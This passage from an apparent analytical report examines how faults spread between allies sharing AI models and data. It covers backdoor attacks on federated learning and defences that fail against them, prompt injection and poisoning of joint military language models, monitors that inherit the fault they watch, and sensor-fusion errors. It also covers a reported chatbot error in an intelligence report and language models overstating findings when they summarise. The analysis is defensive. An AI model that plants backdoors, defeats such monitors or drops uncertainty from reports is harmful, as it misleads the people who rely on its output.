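ABALANCE, the researchers' improved version of an earlier rule, has the best balance. It bases its limit on the updates that a member receives and tightens that limit over time. When members' data differed, only the defences ABALANCE, UBAR and SPP kept the attack's success rate below 50 per cent. The paper's text omits SPP, but its table puts the rate for SPP at 39.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, IBA succeeded at least 67.7 per cent of the time against every defence, whether or not members' data differed.

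The researchers also compared the two arrangements directly, using the smartphone data and a weaker attack. SPP held attack success to roughly 20 per cent with a central server, but success rose to nearly 100 per cent without one. Without a server, each member sees only a few updates, which makes a bad one harder to recognise. Once a member has absorbed part of the fault, its own model also becomes a misleading standard for judging its neighbours.

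The pattern of connections also matters. In a ring, where every member has two neighbours, the attack peaked at 97.8 per cent without any defence, compared with 65.3 per cent in a network of 50 members with ten neighbours each. A ring member with one corrupted neighbour receives half of its input from that neighbour, so it has no honest majority to rely on, even if nearly all the members are honest.

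These experiments used small images and phone data, and the attackers were deliberately trying to get past the defences, so the results don't show how likely an alliance's own classifier is to be corrupted. But they do cast doubt on defences that engineers have tested only with similar data, because allied forces with different terrain and sensors resemble the experiments with dissimilar data, where defence was harder.

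### Proposals for joint military language models

Allies could also train a language model together, perhaps to summarise intelligence or help with planning. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a perspective paper on this possibility from researchers at two South Korean universities and a defence research institute. It proposes threats and countermeasures but reports no experiments.

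It describes four threats. A member might question the joint model repeatedly to extract another country's secrets, or benefit from the model while withholding its own data. A member might also introduce subtle errors into the model's reasoning about missions or equipment, or feed false information into its training so that it gives a distorted picture of an adversary. The last two threats could spread corrupted outputs to every partner.

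Lee and colleagues call all four threats prompt injection, which usually means hiding instructions in the text that a model reads while in use. Such an instruction misleads only A's running copy of the model, so it doesn't reach B through joint training unless A's engineers later train on the misleading answers. If a member instead alters its training data or parameters, as in the paper's misinformation example, the fault can enter the joint model in the next round. This is called poisoning, and the experiments on aggregation are more relevant to it.

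In the proposed technical defence, some language models would devise attacks and others would respond to them, under expert supervision. Once the defences seem good enough, further models would monitor the deployed system for anomalies and refer serious cases to people. On the policy side, experts and AI systems would draft and review common security rules.

The exercises might well uncover weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. But if the allies built the monitoring models from the same joint model, the monitors could have the same fault and fail to flag the joint model's wrong answers. The paper doesn't test whether the defence would find a backdoor with an unknown trigger, or how many false alarms it would raise.

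### Finished models in the AUKUS trials

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, provides the clearest public evidence that allies already exchange models. In April 2023, the three countries tested AI on drones at Upavon in England. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) says the countries exchanged AI models, used them on each other's aircraft and retrained models during flight. Janes (2023) reports that the retraining added new targets and that the partners shared the data and the models.

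Retraining a model in flight is useful when an enemy brings unfamiliar equipment, but the updated model may differ from the one that a partner tested on the ground. If the new training examples are wrong and the partners then share the updated model, they share the error too.

A second project concerns the P-8, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. Its crew drops sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for sounds under water. Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's laboratory, announced in December 2023 that algorithms provided by the UK had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. The UK had thus given an ally a finished tool, which was used on live data.

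The partners have also developed algorithms together. These analyse sounds from all three countries' sonobuoys to help identify submarines, according to the Australian Department of Defence's page on AUKUS achievements. The department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) reports that the partners tested new versions against each other during an American exercise in March 2025. An Australian P-8A then flew with the AI that summer.

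Breaking Defense (2024) counted 120 American, 12 Australian and nine British P-8s. If they all eventually used the same algorithm, one fault could affect 141 aircraft. They do not all use it yet. In a written answer in June 2026, the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the RAF planned to fly the algorithms (Pollard (2026), *Boeing P-8*).

Suppose the shared algorithm has learned to classify the sound of one type of submarine as a fishing boat. An Australian crew and an American crew hear it on different sonobuoys, and both aircraft display "fishing boat". As with the shared drone classifier, the matching results don't confirm the classification. Testing versions against each other would help only if at least one version classified the sound correctly and somebody noticed the disagreement.

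The Australian officer responsible for the AI's safe use, Wing Commander Kate Conroy, describes it as "a helper, not a decider", and says the operators always remain in control. An experienced operator may recognise the sound and overrule the label. That is harder if the algorithm has sorted many recordings and did not flag this one.

The public statements describe joint development and exchanges of data and models, but not the training method, so they don't show whether AUKUS uses federated learning. They also don't report error rates or any test in which one partner's model was deliberately corrupted.

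### Models that learn from a partner's answers

B can inherit a fault from A's model without receiving the model itself. Specialists take a long time to label thousands of sound recordings by hand, so B might let A's classifier suggest the labels and then train its own classifier on them. B's classifier could learn A's errors from those labels, even though B's engineers built it themselves, with its own design and parameters.

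Suppose B has 20,000 recordings, and A's classifier wrongly labels 300 recordings of one submarine type as fishing boats. B's model learns this error. If A's classifier also labelled the test recordings, B's test won't expose the error. When A and B compare results on a real contact, they agree, and both sides think two independent systems have reached the same conclusion.

Ordinary systematic errors spread easily this way because they appear in the labels. A backdoor is less likely to spread. If none of B's recordings contains the trigger, A's model labels them normally, and B's model has no obvious example of the hidden behaviour to copy. This reasoning is less reliable if both countries started from the same base model, since B's copy may already contain the backdoor or may learn more from A's labels than is visible in them.

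No public AUKUS statement describes this kind of training, but Pollard said the UK was receiving data and insights from its partners' use of the sonobuoy algorithms. If those data include labels that the algorithms produced, British engineers would need to know which labels those are before training anything on them. A record that lists the source only as "data from an Australian P-8" would not be enough. A model's provenance therefore has to include the source of its training labels as well as who trained it.

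### One supplier behind several allies

Allies can install the same model without exchanging it, by buying the same equipment. AUKUS is moving toward this with equipment for uncrewed underwater vehicles. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), Australian official David Nockels explains that each country will develop different payloads (the sensors and other devices the vehicles carry). All three countries will be able to buy them, and deliveries should begin in 2027.

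The UK will lead work on three payloads, including a deployable anti-submarine sensor, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. The ministry says the equipment will help detect and classify underwater threats, and that the British, Australian and American fleets will all have access to it. It doesn't say whether AI will do the classifying. If AI does, a fault in a British supplier's software could appear in Australian and American vehicles too.

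The main harm from such a common-mode failure is that allies lose independent checks. Suppose three countries have separately developed classifiers, and each misses a certain type of vessel 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case out of 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three countries use the same classifier on the same recording, they will all miss it in one case out of 20.

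Real systems fall between these figures. Separately developed classifiers often do poorly on the same recordings, while Verma and colleagues point out that partners using the same model can get different results when their sensors pick up different sounds. Different sensors can therefore expose an error caused by noise or a poor angle, but they are much less useful against a fault that the supplier has trained into every copy.

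A shared supplier can also defeat the protections for joint training. Suppose five countries train a model with a median rule, which tolerates two corrupted partners. If three of them have installed the same faulty labelling software, most of the partners are corrupted, even though nobody attacked the three countries separately. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider coordinated attacks on several well-guarded organisations unrealistic, but note that a compromised software update could affect many participants without any coordination between them.

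Additional corrupted members can make a backdoor much more successful. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, trained image classifiers in 875 paired runs and found that adding attackers raised a backdoor's success in every setting where they measured this effect, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. An alliance with five national participants may therefore overestimate its safety if most of them depend on one company, because compromising that company could corrupt several of them at once.

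Using a separate supplier in every country would avoid some of this risk, but smaller allies may not be able to afford their own classifier, and one built from little data could make more accidental errors than the common product. A shared supplier can also send a correction to everyone at once. For the AUKUS payloads, a reasonable compromise might be to buy common sensors while keeping at least one independently trained classifier to check their results. The public plans don't specify whether the buyers will have enough access to the sensors' raw data to do that.

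## Sensor tracks merged into one picture

A classifier judges what a single sensor has picked up, but air-defence crews rarely see those judgements. They see tracks, which software builds from many detections, often by several sensors in several countries. Merging is useful because two mediocre radars can locate a drone better together than either could alone. But it also allows one country's wrong detection to become part of a track that seems to be backed by several countries. The harm a wrong detection does depends heavily on how accurate its sender says it is.

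### From an echo to a track

A radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. Its software separates the echoes of aircraft and drones from those of rain, birds and hills. For each object it accepts, it reports a position, a time and an estimate of its error. The error estimate is usually a variance, the average of the squared errors, so a sensor that is typically wrong by 10 metres has a variance of 100.

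A fault at this stage can add a false drone to the picture or hide a real one. It can also make only the recorded time wrong. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second, a clock error of two seconds misplaces it by 100 metres.

Next, the software tries to match the detection to a track. It projects every existing track forward to the time of the new detection and looks for one close enough to be the same object. If it finds one, it updates that track; otherwise it starts a new one. A wrong position may be closest to another object's track, so two drones flying near each other can swap identities and the hostile one ends up labeled "friendly". A wrong position may also be too far from every track, in which case the software starts a new one and the crew sees two drones where there is one.

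Large position errors can occur without an attacker. A radar whose north is set one degree wrong misplaces an object 30 kilometres away by about 520 metres. Navies deal with this through a procedure called gridlock, in which each ship compares its tracks with those from a designated reference ship and corrects for the difference. But if the reference ship has the fault, the other ships will adjust their correct tracks to match its faulty ones.

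### How software weighs two sensors

When two sensors report the same object, fusion software combines the reports into one estimate. The standard method, inverse-variance weighting, divides each position by its variance, so that the more accurate sensor counts for more:

fused position = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

fused variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the reported positions, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If two uncorrupted, independent sensors each have a variance of 100, the fused variance is 50, and the typical error falls from 10 metres to about 7.

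Now suppose that an honest sensor reports a drone at 0 metres along some line, with a variance of 100. A corrupted sensor reports it at 500 metres and gives its own variance as 1. The honest report gets a weight of 1/100 and the corrupted one a weight of 1, so the fused position is

(0 × 0.01 + 500 × 1) / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 495 metres.

The uncorrupted sensor has moved the fused position by five metres. The fused variance is 0.99, so the crew would take the position to be accurate to about a metre.

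The same false position does much less damage if the corrupted sensor states a larger variance:

| Variance stated by the corrupted sensor | Fused position | Typical error shown to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 m | 1.0 m |
| 100 | 250 m | 7.1 m |
| 10,000 | 5 m | 9.9 m |

The stated variance matters as much to the receiver as the position, and it is harder to check. For an ordinary radar, engineers can calculate the variance from measurements of the equipment. But when a neural network estimates a position from a camera image, it may also estimate the variance, so a fault in its weights can affect both numbers.

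### Noticing that two sensors disagree

Good fusion software tests whether two reports are compatible before it combines them. It squares the distance between them and divides by the sum of their variances. If both sensors are honest and their errors follow the usual bell curve, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. Here it is

(500 − 0)² / (100 + 1) ≈ 2,475,

which is far beyond anything that chance could explain. At least one of the sensors must be wrong about its position or its accuracy, or they are looking at different objects.

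The test can't show which sensor is wrong, because swapping the two reports in the formula gives the same 2,475. The stated accuracy doesn't help either, since it may be the false part.

The result often depends on which report came first. If the corrupted sensor started the track, the software already holds a position of 500 metres with a variance of 1. The uncorrupted sensor's report then looks like an outlier, and a system that discards outliers will reject it. A system that starts a second track instead keeps the report, but leaves the crew with two symbols and no way to choose between them.

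A third sensor can show which of the two reports is wrong. If it reports the drone at 4 metres, with a variance of 100, the test gives 16/200, or 0.08, against the honest sensor and about 2,436 against the corrupted one. The software can then drop the report that fits neither of the others. It has to do so because fusing all three would still put the drone at about 490 metres.

This only works if the third sensor is independent. If it takes its position from the corrupted sensor's track, or runs the same faulty software, it will agree with the wrong report and the accurate sensor will be outvoted. The Romanian trial joined radars from three manufacturers, which helps, but a fault in the software that merges them would still affect the whole picture.

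Small errors are harder to catch. With the variances in the example, a false report passes the 5 per cent test if it lies within about 19.7 metres of the uncorrupted one, and it then moves the fused position almost all the way to the false one. That hardly matters for an interceptor drone that finds its target with its own camera, but it may matter when two vehicles are parked side by side. Operators could choose a stricter test, but at 1,000 comparisons an hour the 5 per cent threshold already produces about 50 false alarms an hour from uncorrupted sensors, which gives them a reason to loosen it instead. At a threshold of 10.83, which uncorrupted sensors exceed only once in 1,000 comparisons, an error of 33 metres passes.

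### Identity, and one report counted three times

Software or an operator also assigns each track an identity, based on clues such as a reply from the aircraft's transponder (a radio device that answers automatically with a code), a classifier's label, the flight path, or a report from another unit. Each new echo corrects the track's position, but the identity tends to stay until somebody has a reason to change it. An identity error caused by a single wrong clue can therefore last much longer than an error in position.

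Several clues are stronger than one, provided that they are separate. The calculation is easiest with odds. Suppose that one in ten of the unknown drones in an area is hostile, so the odds that a new one is hostile are 1 to 9. A classifier then labels it hostile. If the classifier gives that label to 60 per cent of hostile drones and 10 per cent of harmless ones, the label is six times as likely for a hostile drone, and the odds are multiplied by 6:

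1/9 × 6 = 6/9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40 per cent.

At 40 per cent, a crew would normally want another look. Now suppose that the label reaches B by three routes: directly from A, through C's national picture, and through a NATO headquarters that has merged both. If B's software treats them as three independent reports, it multiplies by 6 three times:

1/9 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 216/9 = 24, which is a probability of 24/25, or 96 per cent.

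Nobody has looked at the drone a second time. B has only received the same label by more routes. The 96 per cent figure would be correct if three classifiers with separate errors had each examined the drone, and the messages may look identical in both cases. Intelligence reports can be repeated in the same way, but more slowly.

Double counting also affects positions. Three copies of a report with a variance of 100 give a fused variance of 33 if the software treats them as independent measurements. The track looks more precise than it is, and the consistency test becomes too strict. Suppose an uncorrupted report from another sensor has a variance of 100 and gives a position 25 metres from the track. It would have passed the test against the original report (625/200 is about 3.1), but it fails against the tripled one (625/133 is about 4.7). Repeated copies of a mediocre report can therefore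 make the software reject the independent data that would have corrected it.

In the simplest case, country A sends its estimate to country B, which has no sensor in the area and sends the estimate back as part of its own picture. A's software fuses the two estimates and halves the variance, from 100 to 50. If they repeat the exchange with the new estimate, the variance falls to 25, then 12.5. After five rounds it is about 3, and A's display shows an error of less than 2 metres, although a sensor measured the position only once, with an error of 10 metres.

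A full record of which measurements went into each track would let the software detect the repetition. National systems often don't share that much detail, and partners may not want them to, because it can reveal where a sensor is and how well it works.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers have a method for the case where nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. Julier and Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997. (Covariance extends variance to several directions at once.) Instead of giving both estimates full weight, the method makes them share a total weight of 1:

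1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

x = v × (w × x₁/v₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/v₂)

The software chooses w, a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the resulting uncertainty. If both estimates have a variance of 100, the combined variance is 100 whatever w is. However many times A and B exchange estimates, the stated error now stays at 10 metres.

Covariance intersection still improves the estimate when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one radar has a variance of 4 from north to south and 100 from east to west, while another has the opposite. Covariance intersection gives a variance of about 7.7 in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 3.8, but that is too optimistic if the radars aren't independent. Covariance intersection avoids this risk but gives a less precise track than necessary when they are.

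The same idea can do more harm when applied to identities. Suppose the software gives each of the three "hostile" labels a third of the weight. Together they multiply the odds by 6, as one label would at full weight, and the probability stays at 40 per cent. That is correct if the labels are three copies of one report. If three separate classifiers produced them, however, the evidence justifies 96 per cent, and the crew is left with 40 while a real attacker gets closer. An alliance can't avoid this choice by picking a better formula, because the right weights depend on where the reports came from, and that information is missing.

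*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* explains that the method is conservative, meaning that the uncertainty it computes is no smaller than the actual uncertainty, whatever the unknown overlap between the estimates. In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that no method gives a tighter safe bound for two estimates when their overlap is completely unknown. They note that for three or more estimates, the standard equations may be more cautious than necessary.

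The guarantee holds only if each sender reports its own accuracy correctly. The corrupted sensor in the earlier example reports a position of 500 metres with a variance of 1. Covariance intersection minimizes the uncertainty of the result, so it gives that sensor all the weight and the uncorrupted one none. The fused position is 500 metres with a variance of 1, which is five metres worse than the result of ordinary fusion. The method handles repeated information but does not protect against false information.

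### Which unit reports a track

A unit sends its tracks to other units over a tactical data link, a radio network with fixed message formats. Northrop Grumman's public guide *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* describes these links as a way to distribute information processed from radar, sonar, transponders, electronic-warfare equipment and visual observation.

If five ships all reported the same aircraft, they would clutter the network and the display. The links therefore normally let one unit report it for everyone, a principle described in a US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on the shared tactical picture. Rules on reporting responsibility determine which unit reports the aircraft's location, together with algorithms that decide whether two tracks are the same object. The report's accuracy depends on that unit's sensors.

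Broadly, each unit scores the quality of its own track, and a unit with a clearly better score takes over the reporting. The others keep tracking the aircraft for themselves but stop reporting it. This is a sensible way to save capacity and give everyone the best available data.

A corrupted unit with an inflated score would do more harm here than in the fusion example. There, the software still received the uncorrupted report, even though it gave that report only 1 per cent of the weight. On the link, the uncorrupted units stop reporting the aircraft, so a partner too far away to detect it with its own sensors receives only the corrupted unit's report, marked as high quality, and has nothing to check it against.

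Uncorrupted units can still detect a large error. Their software compares the incoming track with their own radar data, and if the two are far enough apart, it should treat them as separate objects and resume reporting the unit's own track. Partners would then see two symbols for one aircraft. A moderate error is harder to detect because the software accepts the incoming track as the same aircraft, so the unit doesn't report its own.

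The link also has to give every track a number, so that people and computers in different places can refer to the same object. The older Link 11 had 4,092 numbers, while Link 16, which replaced it in many forces, has 524,284. When two units find that they have been tracking one aircraft under two numbers, they must drop one, and the system may later assign it to another object. Computers make the change instantly, but a person who learned the old number may keep using it.

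Crews now have less time to sort out such confusion. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice* describes Ukraine's Delta system, which merges satellite images, radar and drone reconnaissance into one picture. It reports that Delta has cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from about 72 hours to roughly two minutes, a figure that came from a Ukrainian defence official. The paper argues that NATO's main difficulty is speed, integration and trust, not a shortage of sensors, and that trust should rest on technical measures allies can verify. That seems right, but speed and trust conflict when the first report is wrong and the contradicting one arrives three minutes later, when the target may already have been engaged.

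### The *Vincennes* and track 4474

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. It was an honest error within one navy, with no tampered data, no data from allies and no AI system involved. The case is useful because the ship's computers recorded their data on every aircraft. The official inquiry could therefore compare that data with what the crew remembered, in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988).

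According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it, and sent only a civilian transponder code. But the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship.

The F-14 label came from a matching error. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft share. An operator selected the airliner on his console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved toward the ship, but the area in which his equipment read transponder replies stayed near the airfield, because he had to move that area by hand. His display showed a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concludes that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

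The crew, not the ship's computer, attached this code to the airliner's track. The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, a colleague put the label on the large display in front of the captain, and an officer reported an inbound F-14 to the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less. This took about a minute. Less approved the plan to engage, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link and couldn't check the identification himself.

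The airliner's track number may have caused a second confusion. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over Link 11 as track 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* was also tracking it, as 4131, and the system soon used 4131 for both ships. One *Vincennes* operator recalled that the number changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 nautical miles away.

About two minutes before the missile launch, track number 4474 belonged to a different aircraft. That aircraft was 110 nautical miles from the ship, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The tapes show that an operator on *Vincennes* selected it for five seconds. At that time, the airliner was some 20 to 25 miles away, flying at about 360 knots.

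*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical office, links the two. In Cox's account, Captain William Rogers asked for an update on 4474, and somebody answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was true, but it described an American jet descending to its aircraft carrier. Rogers described such an exchange in 1992. The official timeline, from which censors removed many entries before publication, includes the five-second selection but neither the question nor the answer.

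The crew's memories partly support this version. Two men recalled a speed of 445 or 450 knots, close to the jet's and well above the airliner's. But several also recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the jet was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. So some of what the men remembered as a warning may have been an effect of their own missile strike.

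Fogarty gives other explanations for the reports of descent. The petty officer who made most of them may have read out the shrinking distance, which others mistook for altitude, or confused the two on his own display. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The inquiry also found that no track crossover occurred on Link 11, meaning that the link never gave 4131 to two aircraft at once. Someone could still have asked about a number that had changed.

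In *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway (1995) call the exchange of numbers "one possible explanation" for the confusion over altitude. I wouldn't put it more strongly. The tapes show the reassigned number and the five-second selection, but the account of the conversation that would connect them to the captain's decision comes from later recollection.

Even if the number did cause the reports of descent, it is unclear how much those reports influenced the decision to fire. The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report settled the issue. The first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. By then the captain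 was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was heading straight for him and had not replied to his warnings.

Crowe's review also describes a possible case of double counting. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe writes that it wasn't clear whether they had concluded this independently. If they had heard it from him over the voice circuit, the captain's team had only one report, repeated by three people. The officer who passed the report to the captain had the correct altitude available on his console, but he told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

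Commander David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly judged that it was no threat. The US Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* says that, to him, track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the more advanced radar on *Vincennes* gave its crew a better picture, so he didn't pass on his assessment. The effect was the same as when a unit with a lower quality score stops reporting, although no data-link rule kept him from speaking up.

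Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the transponder reading follow the selected aircraft automatically, and reconsider the large displays, which couldn't show altitude. None of the recommendations deals with track numbers.

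## Intelligence reports written or read by AI

On *Vincennes*, three sailors may have repeated one colleague's mistake over a voice circuit, and the confusion lasted a few minutes. A mistake in an intelligence report can be repeated for years, because the report stays in the archive of every agency that received it and analysts can still cite it. Language models now draft these reports, and they also search the archives and summarise what they find.

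It is hard to establish how often AI writes or reads intelligence reports. *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*, an article on the American opinion site Liberty Nation, relays a Politico story in which a CIA official said that the agency had recently used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the defence department's AI service, within five months. Neither article shows how many of the reports that reach allies contain text written by a model.

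### What drops out between the evidence and the partner

Each step in the following hypothetical example is ordinary. Country A intercepts a phone call in which a warehouse clerk tells a friend about a rumour that some crates contain missile launchers. A drone photograph shows six crates outside the warehouse. An analyst in A asks a language model to summarise the evidence, then to turn the summary into a standard report. A releases the report to country B, which files it. Months later, an analyst in B uses an AI search tool to look for launchers in the area.

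| Stage | What the text states | What the next reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "I heard they might be launchers", and a photograph of six crates | Nothing yet |
| Model's summary | Six crates, probably containing launchers, are at the warehouse | The clerk was repeating a rumour |
| Standard report | Six launchers are at the warehouse, according to an intercept and a photograph | The word "probably", and the fact that a model wrote the text |
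| B's archive | A partner service reports six launchers | What kind of evidence A had |
| B's new assessment | Partner reporting indicates that launchers have moved into the area | That the claim depends on one phone call |

Most of these changes have a sensible reason. A summary has to be shorter than the original, and A removes the reference to the intercept so that the enemy doesn't learn which phones A can listen to. The third line is probably the most misleading, because "an intercept and a photograph" looks like two sources confirming each other, when the photograph confirms only that there are crates.

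Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to see how often the models dropped the uncertainty. Several models turned limited findings into broader claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of such an overstatement were nearly five times as high for the models as for human writers, and asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem. The study covered scientific texts and models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages can't be applied to intelligence work. But a scientific qualification ("in this group of patients") and an intelligence one ("according to a man who heard it from someone else") are both easy to cut when a text has to be short.

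The standard report also leaves out the question the analyst asked. "What is in these crates?" and "Could these crates contain launchers?" may produce different answers from the same evidence. Someone who reads the whole chat can see when a question was leading.

### The Chinese ship

The best-documented case of a model's error passing through a formatted report became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published the investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme.

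The finding began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess the intelligence. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which summarizes CNN's account, says the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The chatbot then misidentified the material on board. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials.

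US forces then prepared to intercept the ship. In CNN paragraphs reproduced by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources say armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two say military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

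All four of CNN's sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered its questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported AI failure. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

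The known events took place within US forces, and no account mentions an ally that received the report. No one has alleged poisoning either. The available evidence points to an honest error in which a chatbot gave a wrong answer and an analyst believed it.

The second use of AI probably mattered as much as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* stresses that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. The formatting removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious. An officer shown a chatbot's answer about nuclear components will probably ask what the cargo documents list, but has less reason to ask when the same answer arrives as a normal report from a special operations analyst.

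Officials stopped the operation through a source check, which compares a conclusion with the original evidence rather than with another summary of it. CNN reports only that they "dug deeper into the report", while Perfil writes that they reviewed the original data. If Perfil is right, they could do so because the analyst, the chatbot's answer and the reporting on the manifest all belonged to the same country's military. An allied navy with only the finished report would have had to ask the Americans to look again.

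The timing of the check is less reassuring, because it came when armed personnel were about to board a Chinese ship and any commander would want to be certain. Most reports never lead to anything so dramatic. If the same chatbot had called a cargo of machine tools "missile parts" and the report had only added a line to a file on a shipping company, nobody would have had an urgent reason to recheck it. The errors that remain in archives are therefore likely to be those that seemed unimportant when they arrived.

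One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that, according to several sources, younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is true, analysts who check an answer with a second chatbot may learn little when the two agree, as with the shared drone classifier.

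### One source that becomes two

The news coverage of the ship shows on a small scale how repetition changes a story. CNN quoted a single source who called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, attributes the second remark to "another source", and TechRadar also splits the two quotations between two people. TechRadar's headline refers to nuclear arms on board, but CNN described components of a weapons programme. The Maritime Executive attributes the statement about earlier errors to CNN's "sources", while Israel National News attributes it to one source.

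None of these outlets had new evidence, so the story still depends on CNN's two reporters and their four sources. A reader who collected the articles would find the story in American, Israeli, Indian and Argentine publications, and it would appear to have more sources than it does.

Intelligence officers call this kind of double counting "circular reporting." It can be harder to spot than repeated copies of a track. Software can compare the time and position attached to each copy, but two reports can describe the same event in entirely different words.

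### Curveball

Allies produced the most consequential known case of circular reporting, and no AI was involved. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports about mobile factories in which Iraq was supposedly making biological weapons. They all came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction reconstructed the case in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

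German intelligence officers controlled the source, Curveball. They questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, but did not let the Americans interview him, saying he would refuse to speak to Americans. Only one American official is known to have met him before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The official met him in May 2000 and came away with doubts. The DIA's human-intelligence branch forwarded the reports without establishing whether Curveball was telling the truth, and the commission criticised it for doing little more than passing them on.

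CIA analysts believed the reports, partly because they were detailed and technically plausible. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. The commission found that the estimate did not make clear how heavily this judgement relied on Curveball. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council and cited four sources, of whom Curveball was the most important. The DIA had identified another of the four as a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report.

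In the autumn of 2002, a German official did warn a senior CIA officer that there were doubts about Curveball's mental stability and reliability. People in the officer's division said they had passed this on, but the agency's two top leaders told the commission they didn't remember hearing it. The CIA could not question Curveball directly until March 2004. Two months later it withdrew his reports as fabrications, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied.

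Britain had received the German reports too. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the official British inquiry under Lord Butler, concluded that an allied service's reports about mobile production were seriously flawed, so British assessments that Iraq had recently made biological agents no longer had a basis. London and Washington had agreed on this point largely because both relied on the same man's claims.

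Readers mistook repetition for confirmation in more than one way. People are usually consistent when they retell their own stories, so a hundred reports from one person that fit together are weaker evidence than they look. The other sources seemed to support him, though none had comparable knowledge and one had already been discredited. Each agency that used the reports also made them look more credible to the next, whose readers assumed that somebody closer to the source had checked him.

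Allied sharing can therefore fail in this way even when every computer works properly. Germany restricted access to protect its source, as intelligence services ordinarily do. But the restriction separated the people who could judge the source from the people who were about to act on his information, and the doubts reached them less reliably than the claims did. In the ship case, no similar restriction applied, and the officials who had doubts could look into the matter themselves.

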